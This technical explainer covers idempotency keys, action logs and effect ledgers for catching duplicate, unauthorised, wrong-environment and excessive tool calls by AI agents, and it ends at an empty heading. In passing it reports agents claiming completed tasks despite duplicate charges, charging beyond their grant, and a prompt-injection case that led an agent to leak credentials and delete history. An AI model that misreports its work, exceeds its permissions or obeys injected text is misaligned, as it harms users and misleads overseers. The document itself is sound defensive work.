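# Detecting duplicate, unauthorised and wrong-environment tool calls by AI agents with idempotency keys and action logs

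## Four faults in an agent's tool calls and the records that can reveal them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on other systems, for example by charging a card, sending an email, opening a support ticket or deploying new code. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. The program around the model, known as the harness, runs the function and returns the result. Some calls only read data. Calls that change something outside the agent are known as writes, and these are the ones that do damage when they go wrong.

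An agent's write can go wrong in at least four ways while the agent's own account of its work still looks fine. The write can happen twice, exceed what anyone permitted, reach the live system when the user meant a test, or be one of many when the user wanted only one. Engineers have long prevented repetition with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a write so that the service executes it at most once. Detecting the other faults requires other records. Most measurements of agents' behaviour in this area come from preprints dated August to November 2026. Most of those preprints ran agents against simulated services, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real billing systems.

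### How an agent acts

A model requests tool calls but does not execute them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, the application's code (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application executes the matching code, the application sends back the output with the earlier conversation, and the model replies. An agent repeats this exchange. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the model evaluating the prompt, calling tools and receiving results until it has finished the task.

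Suppose an accounts agent's only instruction is to make one 500-dollar charge to customer C-17 for invoice INV-204. The company runs its billing system in two separate environments, a test copy with made-up cards and a production copy with real ones. When everything works, the model proposes a call to the function create_charge, with the customer, amount and invoice number as arguments, and the harness sends the call to the production copy. The billing service charges the card and returns a receipt, the harness adds the receipt to the conversation, and the model reports that C-17 has paid.

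Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that a tool call consists of an id, the name of the tool and the input, and that the harness uses the id to match a result to its call. Each id identifies a single call, so a second call for the same charge has a new id.

### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose the harness sends the charge and gets no answer for thirty seconds. In *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article for the payment company Stripe, Leach lists three points at which such a call can fail. The connection may fail before the request arrives, the service may stop halfway through the work, or the service may finish but the connection drop before the answer gets back. If the connection never opened, the caller can safely retry, but in the other two cases it cannot know whether a retry is safe.

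The request may also still be on its way and take effect after the caller has given up (a late commit). In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) calls two hidden outcomes "observation-equivalent" if the caller is equally likely to get any given response under both, and if every lookup made before the effect becomes visible also returns the same result. After a timeout, three outcomes are equivalent in this way: the write never ran, it ran but the response was lost, or it is still in flight. Li built a sandbox of six simulated services and compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out write had gone through. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% for pairs of independent runs of the same situation. The hidden outcome therefore made no visible difference to what the agents did, as expected from the definition.

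Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe the same gap as a split between two channels, the response the agent sees and the effect on the server. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, add that "unknown" describes only the caller's knowledge, since the card was either charged or it wasn't. Inside a database system this doubt is temporary, because the machines involved run a recovery protocol that determines the outcome. An outside billing service runs no such protocol with the agent's harness, so the doubt lasts until the service offers a way to resolve it, such as a status lookup.

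The agent still has to do something about INV-204. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, worked out where each choice leads when a call has timed out and a lookup then finds nothing. Applied to the invoice, their scoring gives these numbers of charges on the card:

| Choice after the timeout | The first call never ran | The first call is still running | The first call ran, but the lookup is out of date |
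|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a changed key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the retry with the original key gives the correct result in every column. The counts follow from the rules of a simulator in which the service keeps every key forever, while a real service may well delete keys. The counts also show that never retrying fails when the first call did not run, because the company then does not get its 500 dollars.

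### Why an agent's retry differs from a program's

An ordinary payment program needs only a few lines of code to keep a request in memory and resend it with the same key after a timeout. An agent has no stored request to resend unless its harness keeps one. The error goes into the conversation, and the model writes a new call.

An agent may repeat a call for reasons other than a timeout. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, also lists ambiguous results and a truncated context window. Truncation means the model no longer receives the earlier part of the conversation, which may include the first call. The paper's example is an agent that opens the same support ticket twice.

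Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that an agent restarted from an earlier saved state tends to write a slightly different request the second time. Existing protections assume that a caller repeats its request exactly, so the service accepts the changed request as new. For INV-204, the second call might have "Invoice 204, second try" in its description field, and a detector that looks for identical text would miss it. Trofimov and Novikov add that a reissued call may produce a different effect altogether, which leaves two effects where the user asked for one and no duplicate to find.

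Keys have this problem too when the model supplies them. Li studied cases in which every simulated write accepted a key and an agent reissued a call while the original was still in flight. In 432 cases the agent reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. A key is meant to identify the charge rather than each call that attempts it, so changing the key for a retry defeats its purpose.

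Unlike a conventional retry routine, some models can change which key they choose when only the wording of the prompt changes. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a valid key and a useless extra one. Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it called it an "Alternative key string". The wording made no difference to two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which chose the valid key all 40 times under each description.

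### Operations, attempts and effects

Much confusion about duplicates comes from using one word, "call", for three things. An operation is one action that is meant to happen a set number of times, usually once. An attempt is one sending of a call for that operation, and a retry is a further attempt at the same operation. An effect is the change that an attempt made at the service. Trofimov and Novikov keep these apart in their formal notation, and record separately what the caller observed of each attempt: confirmed, failed or unknown. Their example is an invoice that an agent pays twice. The same history for INV-204 runs as follows:

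```
operation   charge C-17 500 dollars for INV-204, once
attempt 1   create_charge(C-17, 500, INV-204)
effect 1    card charged 500 dollars
observed    no answer, outcome unknown
attempt 2   create_charge(C-17, 500, INV-204)
effect 2    card charged 500 dollars
observed    success
```

This example involves one operation, two attempts and two effects, but the agent has seen only one success. Calls with identical text do not necessarily belong to the same operation. If C-17 owed 500 dollars on each of two invoices and the calls left out the invoice numbers, two identical calls would be two legitimate operations.

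A call is idempotent if it leaves the same state whether it runs once or several times. Setting the status of INV-204 to "paid" is idempotent, but charging 500 dollars is not, and an idempotency key makes such a call safe to retry. The client picks an identifier for the operation and sends it with every attempt. Leach describes how the service handles a retry after each of the three failures. If the first request never arrived, the identifier is new and the service processes the charge normally. If the work stopped halfway, the service finishes it, or starts again if it had cleanly undone the first attempt. If only the response was lost, the service resends the stored response.

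The idea predates language models and comes from distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines exchange messages over a network that may lose them. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, cites Pat Helland's 2012 article in the magazine *ACM Queue* for the point that stable identities help make operations safe to retry. Payment services made the principle a routine feature. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a service that saves the first result for each key and returns it to any later request with the same key, or reports an error if that request has different parameters.

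Researchers working on agents adopted idempotency keys in 2026. *Agent-First Tool API* requires a key for every tool that writes, and Mansoor and colleagues put keys into a wrapper that also checks the service's state before any retry. The limit for now is probably that many services don't accept keys. In Li's sandbox, which follows the conventions of production services, only two of eleven non-idempotent writes accept one, and Li suspects that many real interfaces support them even less.

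An idempotency key prevents a second effect but does not by itself leave a history to inspect. Two records provide that history. The action log, on the agent's side, holds each call that the model proposed, the harness allowed and sent, and the service answered. The effect ledger, on the service's side, holds the effects that took place. Xu kept the two in separate stores and crashed the agent's runtime just after an effect, before it could record completion. With the comparison against the service's side switched off, all 100 such crashes stayed unresolved. The keys had worked and no duplicates had occurred, but this could not be determined from the agent's side alone.

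The agent's final report is a poor substitute for either record. Li counted 1,279 episodes in which the effect ledger showed at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it both reported completion and named no operation as uncertain.

### The faults on invoice INV-204

Idempotency keys were designed to prevent the second charge. The first attempt takes effect, but the response is lost, so the agent tries again and C-17 pays 1,000 dollars. If both attempts carry the same key and the billing service honours it, the second attempt returns the first receipt without charging the card again. Without a key, the action log shows two attempts, the first with an unknown outcome, and the effect ledger shows whether both charged the card. The network can also deliver a single request twice (redelivery), in which case the log shows one attempt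 and only the ledger shows two effects.

Next, suppose the model finds a 400-dollar item in the same email thread, adds it to the bill and charges 900 dollars. This is one operation with one attempt and one effect, so an idempotency key would only ensure that the service charges the wrong amount exactly once. Catching the fault requires comparing the call with a grant, a stored permission that names the action, its scope, its lifetime and how often the agent may use it. Xu's results suggest that this check works independently of deduplication. A runtime that rejected invalid authority before sending let through none of 100 unauthorised actions, while a runtime without the check let through all 100. A version with the check but no protection against replays did as well as the full system. Those trials used invalid or stale permissions, not inflated amounts, and the target was a small database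 under the experimenter's control. Still, deduplication is unlikely to help catch an inflated amount.

In the wrong-environment case, a developer asks the agent to rehearse the INV-204 charge on the test copy, but the harness still holds the production credential from an earlier job, so the service charges the real card. The function name and arguments are the same as in a proper test, and the service returns an ordinary success response. In Stripe's sample calls, the credential begins with "sk_test" but the request address has no such mark, so a log of function names and arguments could miss the difference. The idempotency key doesn't prevent the charge, because the production copy has no record of the key and treats the charge as new. A record of the environment the call actually reached exposes the fault, as long as that environment is verified by some means other than the label in the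 harness's settings.

Finally, the agent looks up INV-204, gets back a list of forty customers with unpaid invoices, and charges them all. Each charge has its own invoice, its own key, one attempt and one effect. A narrow grant (C-17 only, one use) would stop this. But many companies would presumably write a broader one, such as permission to charge any customer with an overdue invoice, and each of the forty calls would then pass when checked individually. The fault is in the total, so detecting it requires counting the operations and comparing the count with a limit for the task.

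In all four cases, the action log can look orderly on its own. The fault becomes visible when someone compares the log with information that did not come from the model.

| Fault | On INV-204 | Record that exposes it | Does a key help directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated effect | C-17 pays 500 dollars twice | Effect ledger, matched to the operation in the action log | Yes, if every attempt carries the same key and the service honours it |
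| Unauthorised call | C-17 pays 900 dollars | Grant, compared with the arguments in the action log | No |
| Wrong environment | A test run charges the real card | Verified environment, stored with each call | No |
| Too many calls | Forty customers pay instead of one | Count of operations, set against the task's limit | No, each charge has a key of its own |

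## Choosing identifiers and building idempotency keys

An idempotency key protects the INV-204 charge only if every attempt at that charge carries it and no other charge does. A tool call already comes with several candidates for the key, but most meet only one of these two requirements.

### Six identifiers on one charge

Developers will probably first try using the tool-call ID as the idempotency key. It stays the same if the harness resends a request after a dropped connection, but changes if the model writes the call again after a timeout. In the second case, a service that received this ID as its key would charge C-17 twice.

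The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, also gives each request an ID. In the current version, dated 28 July 2026, a tool can reply that it needs more input, and the client then resends the call with that input. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a different request ID when the call is resent, so the request ID works like an attempt ID. The harness should still create its own attempt ID each time it sends a call, because many services don't use MCP and every attempt needs a distinct ID in the action log.

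The harness creates the operation ID once, when it first accepts the charge, saves it before sending anything, and reuses it for every attempt. The idempotency key can be the same string or derived from it, but the key stops working once the service deletes it, while the operation ID lasts as long as the company's records. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* recommends putting a local identifier in the metadata of each object the service creates, so that the company can later match the object to its own records. The operation ID works well as this identifier.

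A grant ID identifies the stored permission behind a call, and a retry normally uses the same grant as the first attempt. A trace ID links everything that happened in one agent run, mainly for debugging. According to mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, the protocol now documents fixed field names for passing trace information between systems. If an agent made forty charges in one run and sent the trace ID as the idempotency key, the service would process the first charge and reject or ignore the other thirty-nine.

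| Identifier | Who creates it | How long it lives | On a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call ID | Model provider, for each call the model writes | As long as the conversation | Same if the harness resends, new if the model rewrites the call |
| Attempt ID | Harness, at each sending | As long as the action log | New |
| Operation ID | Harness, on first accepting the action | As long as the action log | Same |
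| Idempotency key | Harness, before the first attempt | Until the service deletes it | Same |
| Grant ID | Permission system, on approval | Until the grant expires or runs out of uses | Same |
| Trace ID | Tracing software, at the start of a run | As long as the trace records | Usually the same within a run, new after a restart |

### Ways to derive the key

A badly derived key can cause two kinds of error. In a split, two attempts at one operation get different keys, so the service charges the card twice. In a merge, two intended operations get the same key, so the service returns the first one's receipt for the second, and the second payment never happens. Merges are probably harder to notice, because the agent holds a valid receipt for each payment and there is no overcharged customer to complain.

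**Random keys.** Stripe suggests a version 4 UUID, a standard format for long random identifiers. Two random keys practically never coincide, so there is little risk of treating different operations as one. The risk is that one operation gets several keys, which happens if the software generates a new key for every call. Stripe's client libraries can create keys automatically for the retries they make themselves, but an agent that reissues a charge starts a separate library call, which gets a new automatic key. For retries across separate calls or process restarts, Stripe tells developers to save one key per operation and use it for every attempt. The automatic keys could easily give a developer false confidence, since they work in a test that only drops the connection.

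**A hash of the arguments.** A hash function turns any text into a short digest, and the same text always gives the same digest. The harness could therefore compute the key from the call's arguments and store nothing. Bhayani, in *Designing Idempotent API Endpoints for Payments*, describes how hashing whole requests can both miss duplicates and suppress genuine requests. Reordered fields, extra spaces, and timestamps or login tokens that change with every retry all produce a new hash for the same request. Two genuine 100-dollar transfers to the same person have the same hash, so the service suppresses the second.

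Some designs try to separate genuine repeat payments from retries by adding a **time bucket** (the time rounded down to a fixed interval) to the hash. With 300-second buckets, a retry after 30 seconds gets a new key if the first attempt fell in the last 30 seconds of its bucket. If first attempts are spread evenly across the bucket, this happens to 30/300, or 10%, of retries. In general, with buckets of *b* seconds, a retry after *d* seconds gets a new key with probability *d/b*, and always does once *d* reaches *b*.

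The bucket also merges many payments that the user meant to be separate. Two identical payments *g* seconds apart merge with probability 1 − *g/b*, which is 80% for payments a minute apart in 300-second buckets. Hour-long buckets would split under 1% of the 30-second retries, but would merge about 98% of payments a minute apart. No bucket size fixes both errors, because the timing of two calls doesn't show whether the user wanted one payment or two.

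An idempotency key can use **a position in a stored workflow**. If a workflow engine records that the charge is step 4 of run 81, "run 81, step 4" is a reasonable key. The key stays the same if the agent rewords the arguments, and it distinguishes two identical payments at different steps. But agents often have no fixed sequence of steps. After a restart, the agent might look up the invoice twice and reach the charge at step 5, so the same charge would get two different keys. It might also make a different charge at step 4 and send the old key with a new request. Position works if the engine has stored what each step is for, not just how many steps have run.

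**A key fixed per operation.** The harness creates a key when it accepts the operation, saves it with the full request, and attaches it to every attempt. The key can be random. This is the best of the five options for agents, but the harness must recognise when a newly written call is a retry of an existing operation.

A business identifier often makes that possible. Stripe gives the example of deriving a key from a shopping cart's ID, and for INV-204 the harness could allow one charge per invoice number. If customers pay in instalments, the identifier needs an instalment number too. If there is no such identifier, the harness could give the model an operation ID after a timeout and ask it to include that ID in any retry. MCP's guidance recommends a similar method for shopping baskets and other stored state, in which the tool returns an explicit handle and the model passes it back with later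 calls. The model might still attach the wrong operation ID, so the harness should compare the new call with the saved request before sending it.

| Source of the key | Reworded retry of one charge | Two identical charges that C-17 owes |
|---|---|---|
| Random, new for each call | Different keys: split | Different keys: correct |
| Hash of all arguments | Different keys: split | Same key: merge |
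| Hash with a time bucket | Different keys: split | Merge if both fall in one bucket |
| Workflow position | Correct if the step keeps its position | Different keys: correct |
| Fixed per operation | Correct if the harness recognises the retry | Correct if the harness recognises a new operation |

### Deriving keys when the agent rewords its call

For AI agents, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends building the key by hashing the workflow ID, the task type and the request body. It warns against using timestamps and UUIDs generated at retry time. The warning is correct, and it is consistent with Stripe's preference for random keys, since a UUID generated once and saved before the first attempt doesn't change on a retry.

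The advice to hash the request body is more doubtful. AWS expects the same logical operation always to produce the same key, which holds if a program resends the same body. But Zheng and colleagues found that restarted agents tend to write slightly different requests. Here is what happens if the agent's second INV-204 call differs only in its description, and the service compares all parameters when it sees a repeated key:

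```
attempt 1   C-17, 500 dollars, INV-204, "Invoice 204"
attempt 2   C-17, 500 dollars, INV-204, "Invoice 204, second try"

key from the whole body             two keys, two charges
key from customer and invoice       one key, but the bodies differ: error
saved key with the saved body       one key, same body: one charge
```

The error on the second line is useful because it shows that the service detected different content under the same key, and the card was charged only once. To detect this, the service stores a fingerprint, which is a digest of the request's content, beside the key. If the key is itself a hash of the whole body, any change to the body also changes the key, so the service finds no earlier fingerprint to compare.

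It therefore seems better to build the key from only the fields that define the operation, and leave everything else to the fingerprint. The amount is a good test of this. Suppose the agent retries with 505 dollars because it has decided to add a fee. A key that includes the amount produces a second charge, while a key built from the customer and invoice alone produces an error that someone can investigate. (The harness can keep a fingerprint of its own too, and include the environment in it.)

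To complete the payment after a timeout, the harness should send the saved body and ignore the model's new description. AWS also recommends passing the parent workflow's key, or a key derived from it in a fixed way, to any agent that receives part of the work. Otherwise, a parent agent could delegate the INV-204 charge twice, and each subagent might correctly create and save its own key.

### What the service does with a key

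Payment companies developed their own rules for keys, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a common version. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is an active draft in an IETF working group. Version 08, dated 22 October, expires on 25 April 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. The draft is not yet a standard, and most of its rules for services are recommendations. According to the draft, a client can't assume that an unfamiliar service will honour a key, so the harness's developer has to read the service's documentation to know whether adding one will have any effect.

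Under the draft, a service that requires a key should return error 400 if a request lacks one. When a new key arrives, the service processes the request normally. If the same key and content arrive while the first request is still running, the service should return error 409, a conflict. If the key arrives with different content, it should return error 422. To compare requests, the service may build a fingerprint from the whole request or from selected fields.

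An agent's harness needs to handle the 409 carefully, because it looks like a failure even though the charge may be about to succeed. Stripe advises waiting and retrying with the same key and parameters, since a new key can start a second operation. If the harness instead passes the bare error to the model, the model may well treat the charge as rejected and propose a new one.

If a retry arrives after the first request has finished, version 07 of the draft *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) called for the service to return the earlier result, whether success or error. Version 08 instead calls for a response consistent with completing the request as the user intended, which seems to let a service finish work that failed the first time.

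Version 1 of Stripe's API returns the saved response even if it was a 500 error. In version 2, Stripe tries to complete the failed work and returns an updated response.

| Situation | IETF draft, version 08 | Stripe, version 1 of its interface |
|---|---|---|
| No key | Error 400 if the service requires one | Stripe recommends a key on every POST request |
| First request still running | Error 409 | Error 409; wait, then retry with the same key |
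| First request finished | A response consistent with the user's intent | The saved response, including errors |
| Same key, different content | Error 422 | An error |
| Old key | The service sets and publishes its own policy | Kept at least 24 hours, then possibly treated as new |

An agent could get stuck on a saved 500 error, because each retry with the correct key returns the same error and changing the key looks like the only way to make progress. But Stripe warns that a request that returned 500 may still have taken effect. It tells developers to look up the object, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard and check for notifications before trying a new key. Stripe doesn't save a result if it rejects a request before execution begins, for example because of an invalid parameter or a rate limit, so the agent can fix the problem and try again.

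Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015) records Stripe's change to comparing the content of requests that share a key. Before that, Stripe rejected a reused key only if it arrived at a different endpoint, meaning a different address in the interface. A service that still works this way may answer a changed charge request with the original receipt, leaving the agent no sign that its change had no effect.

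The service also has to keep customers' keys apart. Jena and colleagues recommend that it combine each key with attributes of the client that only the service knows, so that an attacker who guesses a key can't retrieve someone else's receipt. A simple example is Ad Context Protocol's *Module adcp.server.idempotency*, code for a protocol used in automated advertising, which stores the caller's identity with each key, along with a digest of the request, the response and an expiry time. The code puts the request into a standard form before hashing it, which avoids the problem Bhayani raises with field order and spacing. It also marks repeated responses as replays, as Stripe does with the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true". The harness should save this mark because it shows that the attempt caused no new effect.

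### When the key expires before the retry

Services keep keys for very different lengths of time. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and has a 30-day window in version 2. Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours. In *idempotency support*, the payment company Nuvei gives a window of only 15 minutes, after which it treats a request with the same key as a new operation.

Fifteen minutes or a day is plenty for a program that retries within seconds, but an agent may have to wait for a person. Suppose the harness requires human approval before any retry with an unknown outcome, and the approver is away:

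```
Monday 09:00      attempt 1 with key K: card charged, no answer
Tuesday 09:00     the service deletes K after 24 hours
Wednesday 21:00   a person approves the retry, 60 hours after attempt 1
Wednesday 21:00   attempt 2 with key K: card charged again
```

C-17 still pays twice, even though every attempt carries the correct key. The fingerprint can't reveal the duplicate because the service deleted it along with the key. Stripe says that once the window has passed, the client should find out what happened to the first attempt, or contact Stripe support if it can't, rather than retry with the old key or a new one.

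The same delay is usually harmless if it comes before the first attempt. A key that the harness created on Monday and first sent on Wednesday is new to the service, and its 24 hours start on Wednesday. The exception would be a service that requires keys with a built-in date, which the IETF draft allows. It is probably safest to get approval before the first attempt and let that approval cover retries with the same key and body within the 24-hour window. The harness then needs to save the time of the first attempt and block automatic retries near the end of the window.

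Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, worked out this comparison for payment pipelines, which process a stream of orders and save their progress at checkpoints. After a crash, a pipeline repeats everything since the last checkpoint. Sharma calculates the greatest age a record can have when the pipeline processes it for the second time:

*H = c + p + d + r + δ(d + r) + Λ*

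Here *c* is the time between checkpoints, *p* the minimum pause between them, *d* the longest expected outage and *r* the restart delay. The term *δ(d + r)* covers the time to clear the backlog, and *Λ* is how late a record may arrive. The service must keep its keys for longer than *H*. In Sharma's worked example, a pipeline with a 60-second checkpoint interval, a 30-second restart delay and a 45-minute outage has an *H* of 1.54 hours, well under 24 hours. For an agent, *H* would also need to include the longest wait for approval, and a 60-hour wait alone would put it above 24 hours.

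Sharma ran 16 selected scenarios with a real message broker, a pipeline process that was actually killed, and a stand-in for the payment provider. All 16 gave the predicted result. In a matched control, where the provider never deleted its keys, the second charge didn't occur. The wider set of 630 pipelines is weaker evidence because Sharma generated it and wrote many of the faults to match particular checks.

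Sharma also found that simulating a five-minute outage would find only 15% of the faults, and that finding all of them would require simulating a 12-hour outage. If every retry in a test suite follows within seconds, the suite will pass even when keys expire too soon to cover a longer outage.

### What the Model Context Protocol offers

Many agents reach services through an MCP server, a program that presents a service's functions as tools. The current specification describes fields for a tool call's name, arguments, metadata and, where the tool asked for more input, the answers, but none for an idempotency key. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency as stating that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

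The July version arguably makes a shared record of keys more important. The protocol no longer has sessions, so any copy of a server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If each copy stores keys only in its own memory, a retry may reach a copy that doesn't have the key. A server that runs in several copies therefore needs one shared store of keys, even though the protocol no longer requires shared storage.

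MCP lets a server describe a tool as idempotent. The March 2025 version introduced the label for this, idempotentHint, which defaults to false. It indicates whether a client can safely call the tool again with the same arguments. A later post on these labels by Model Context Protocol (2026) gives "Safe to retry on failure" as an example of how a client might use it. But the post also says that the label is a hint, that an untrusted server can set it falsely, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should enforce it elsewhere. The July 2026 specification keeps such labels optional and still requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

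A server can also mislabel a tool by mistake. In slides for an MCP developer summit, Munjal describes a tool called "ensure_user" that looked almost read-only but replaced the user's access key on every call. Three retries locked out three integrations. Even an accurate label covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't guarantee that a charge is safe to retry if the agent has reworded the arguments.

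Until the protocol has a field for keys, developers can put one in the tool's arguments or in the metadata, which accepts custom fields. The metadata is probably the better place, since the harness can fill it in without involving the model. The server must then read that field and pass the key on to the billing service. If it drops the key, the charge will be unprotected even though the harness's log shows it as protected.

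### Who should choose the key

RetryBench, the October 2026 test of retry decisions by Liu and colleagues, includes a precise rule for when a retry is justified. In slightly simplified notation:

*justified = protected(key) or, for every possible world w, ended(w) and no effect(w)*

The first condition holds if the service guarantees that the chosen key covers the same operation and content, and hasn't expired. The second holds if what the agent has seen is enough to establish that the first attempt ended without taking effect and can't take effect later. A status report that the service guarantees to be final satisfies the second condition, but a lookup that finds no INV-204 charge doesn't, because the lookup may be out of date or the charge may still be running. The retry after 60 hours satisfies neither condition unless someone first obtains a final status report.

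The rule is to judge the agent's decision separately from the result. An agent may retry without protection against duplicates and still cause none because the first attempt never ran. A test that only counted duplicates would score this unsafe retry as a success.

Liu and colleagues used the rule to study how models choose between keys. Each prompt stated the service's full rules, including that a different key gives no protection, and then gave the original key. Some prompts also gave a second, useless key. Without the second key, GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly in all 40 decisions. When the second key was present, Luna's choices depended on the label, as described earlier. Of its 30 failures under the label "Candidate recovery key", 11 were retries with the useless key and 19 left the payment or other task unresolved.

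The result didn't depend on a single phrase. Luna chose correctly in 27 of 120 decisions across three new phrasings that called the extra key a recovery key, compared with 113 of 120 across three neutral phrasings. Explicit disclaimers had mixed results: Luna scored 39 of 40 when the prompt described the extra key as unrelated and "not suggested for use", but 25 of 40 when the disclaimer was "not an endorsement". Rewording the prompt until the model chooses correctly is therefore a fragile solution.

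The harness should manage idempotency keys instead of the model. If the tool has no key argument and the harness attaches the saved key, the model can't adopt a useless key, nor can it omit or alter the right one, as agents sometimes did in Li's sandbox. The harness can also apply the retry rule whenever the service's guarantees determine whether to retry. In a second experiment, where no key was available, GPT-5.6 Terra and an older model, GPT-5.4, retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. Neither choice was clearly right, but the order of the options shouldn't affect whether a company charges a card again.

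RetryBench didn't test a harness that attaches keys, so this design is an inference from its results. The study covers only four simulated software tasks, such as opening an issue and publishing a release, with phrasings the researchers chose and the models' reasoning turned off. Each test ended after one decision. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray key could reach a model through a tool log or a retrieved example, but they don't estimate how often this happens. The exact scores may therefore be a poor guide to billing agents in general. But attaching a saved key takes little code, so it is worth doing even if most models would choose correctly.

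## Recording each action so that it can be checked

Software in three places can record an agent's calls: the harness, a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the service that carries out the action.

### What each recording point misses

The harness handles each call before any other program does, so it can record what the model proposed, which permission applied and whether the harness refused the call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that harness code should write these records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

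The harness's log can miss retries made by the software it calls. Suppose the harness calls the billing company's client library once, the request times out, and the library resends the charge on its own. Two requests go out, but the harness logs one attempt and the model receives one result. *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for tracing software, recommends a separate record for each time a web request is sent, with a count of the resends. But if a library offers no way to observe each sending, the conventions permit one record for the whole exchange, which hides the retries. The count also goes up when a server redirects a request, so a resend isn't always a second attempt at the charge. The simplest remedy is probably to turn off the library's automatic retries, where it allows that, and let the harness make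 every retry.

A gateway is a separate program that the agent's tool calls pass through on their way to the service. It can record each request, including retries that a library makes on its own, and it can block a call or hold it for approval. It can record only the traffic that passes through it, so a gateway between the harness and an MCP server records the call to that server but not the requests that the server then makes to the billing service. It also can't record calls that the harness refused, because they never reach it.

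Only the service has a direct record of the effects. Its ledger includes charges from redelivered requests, late commits, and charges that another program made with the agent's credential. But the service has no copy of the user's instruction or of the grant, and its ledger doesn't show whether a second charge is a duplicate or legitimate unless the requests carried an operation ID or an idempotency key.

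| Event | Harness | Gateway | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness refuses a proposed charge | Recorded | Missed | Missed |
| A client library resends the charge | Recorded only if the library exposes it | Recorded if the library's traffic passes through | Recorded if the request arrives |
| The network delivers one request twice | Missed | Missed if the copy arises after the gateway | Recorded |
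| The charge takes effect after the timeout | Missed | Missed, unless a late answer passes through | Recorded |
| Another program uses the agent's credential | Missed | Missed if the program bypasses the gateway | Recorded |

For a single billing agent, it seems best to keep the action log in the harness and compare it with the service's records. A gateway is more useful when several agents share the same tools, because it can record all their calls in one format.

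### The fields of one record

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call by the chain of people and programs whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the context and the evidence available for an audit. Shah and Kathrotia's list for an action adds the approval's ID and the number of times the agent has used that approval. A log for finding duplicates also needs an idempotency key and fields that separate operations from attempts, which neither list includes.

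Here is a minimal record for INV-204, in a case where the first attempt charged the card but the response never arrived:

| Field | Value for INV-204 | When the harness writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation ID | op-204 | Before sending |
| Attempt ID | op-204-a1 | Before sending |
| Idempotency key | K-61 | Before sending |
| Tool | create_charge | Before sending |
| Normalised arguments | 50,000 cents, USD, C-17, INV-204 | Before sending |
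| Caller | Accounts agent, run 81, acting for a named clerk | Before sending |
| Grant | G-12: charge C-17 500 dollars for INV-204, one use | Before sending |
| Claimed environment | Production, from the harness's settings | Before sending |
| Verified environment | Production, from the account ID that the service reports | Before sending if the service offers a check, otherwise afterwards |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule set 14 | Before sending |
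| Times | Reserved 10:00:00, sent 10:00:01, gave up 10:00:31 | At each step |
| Result | No answer after 30 seconds | After the timeout |
| Effect reference | Charge ch-88 | After a lookup |

Normalised arguments are arguments in one standard form. A model might write the same amount as "500", "500.00" or "$500", and a simple comparison would treat these as three different charges. Converting amounts to cents and putting the fields in a fixed order prevents such mismatches. The harness should also keep the original text, because a fault in the conversion could make two different requests look the same.

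The record of a policy decision should include the version of the rules, since they may change before an investigation begins. Times and approvals are also easy to leave out. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. The logs never contained times and rarely contained approvals. The monitor could therefore do little more than flag risky types of action, and it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

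An optional field records the source of the content that led to the call. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a software issue containing hidden instructions, leaks the developer's credentials and deletes the project's history. In that example, the log contains only ordinary-looking tool calls. For the 900-dollar charge on INV-204, a link to the email with the extra 400-dollar item would help an investigator work out why the amount changed.

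Shah and Kathrotia tested how much such fields help, using 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with injected faults. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults, while their full record exposed 98.3%. Neither flagged a harmless run. The gap probably overstates what a billing company would gain. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the record and the six families of faults, and several families involved the agent's memory or summaries of earlier conversation, which a log of tool calls was unlikely to cover. Removing the fields for authorisation and saved server state from the full record reduced the share of faults traced to the correct step from 98.3% to 65.0%.

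### What OpenTelemetry covers

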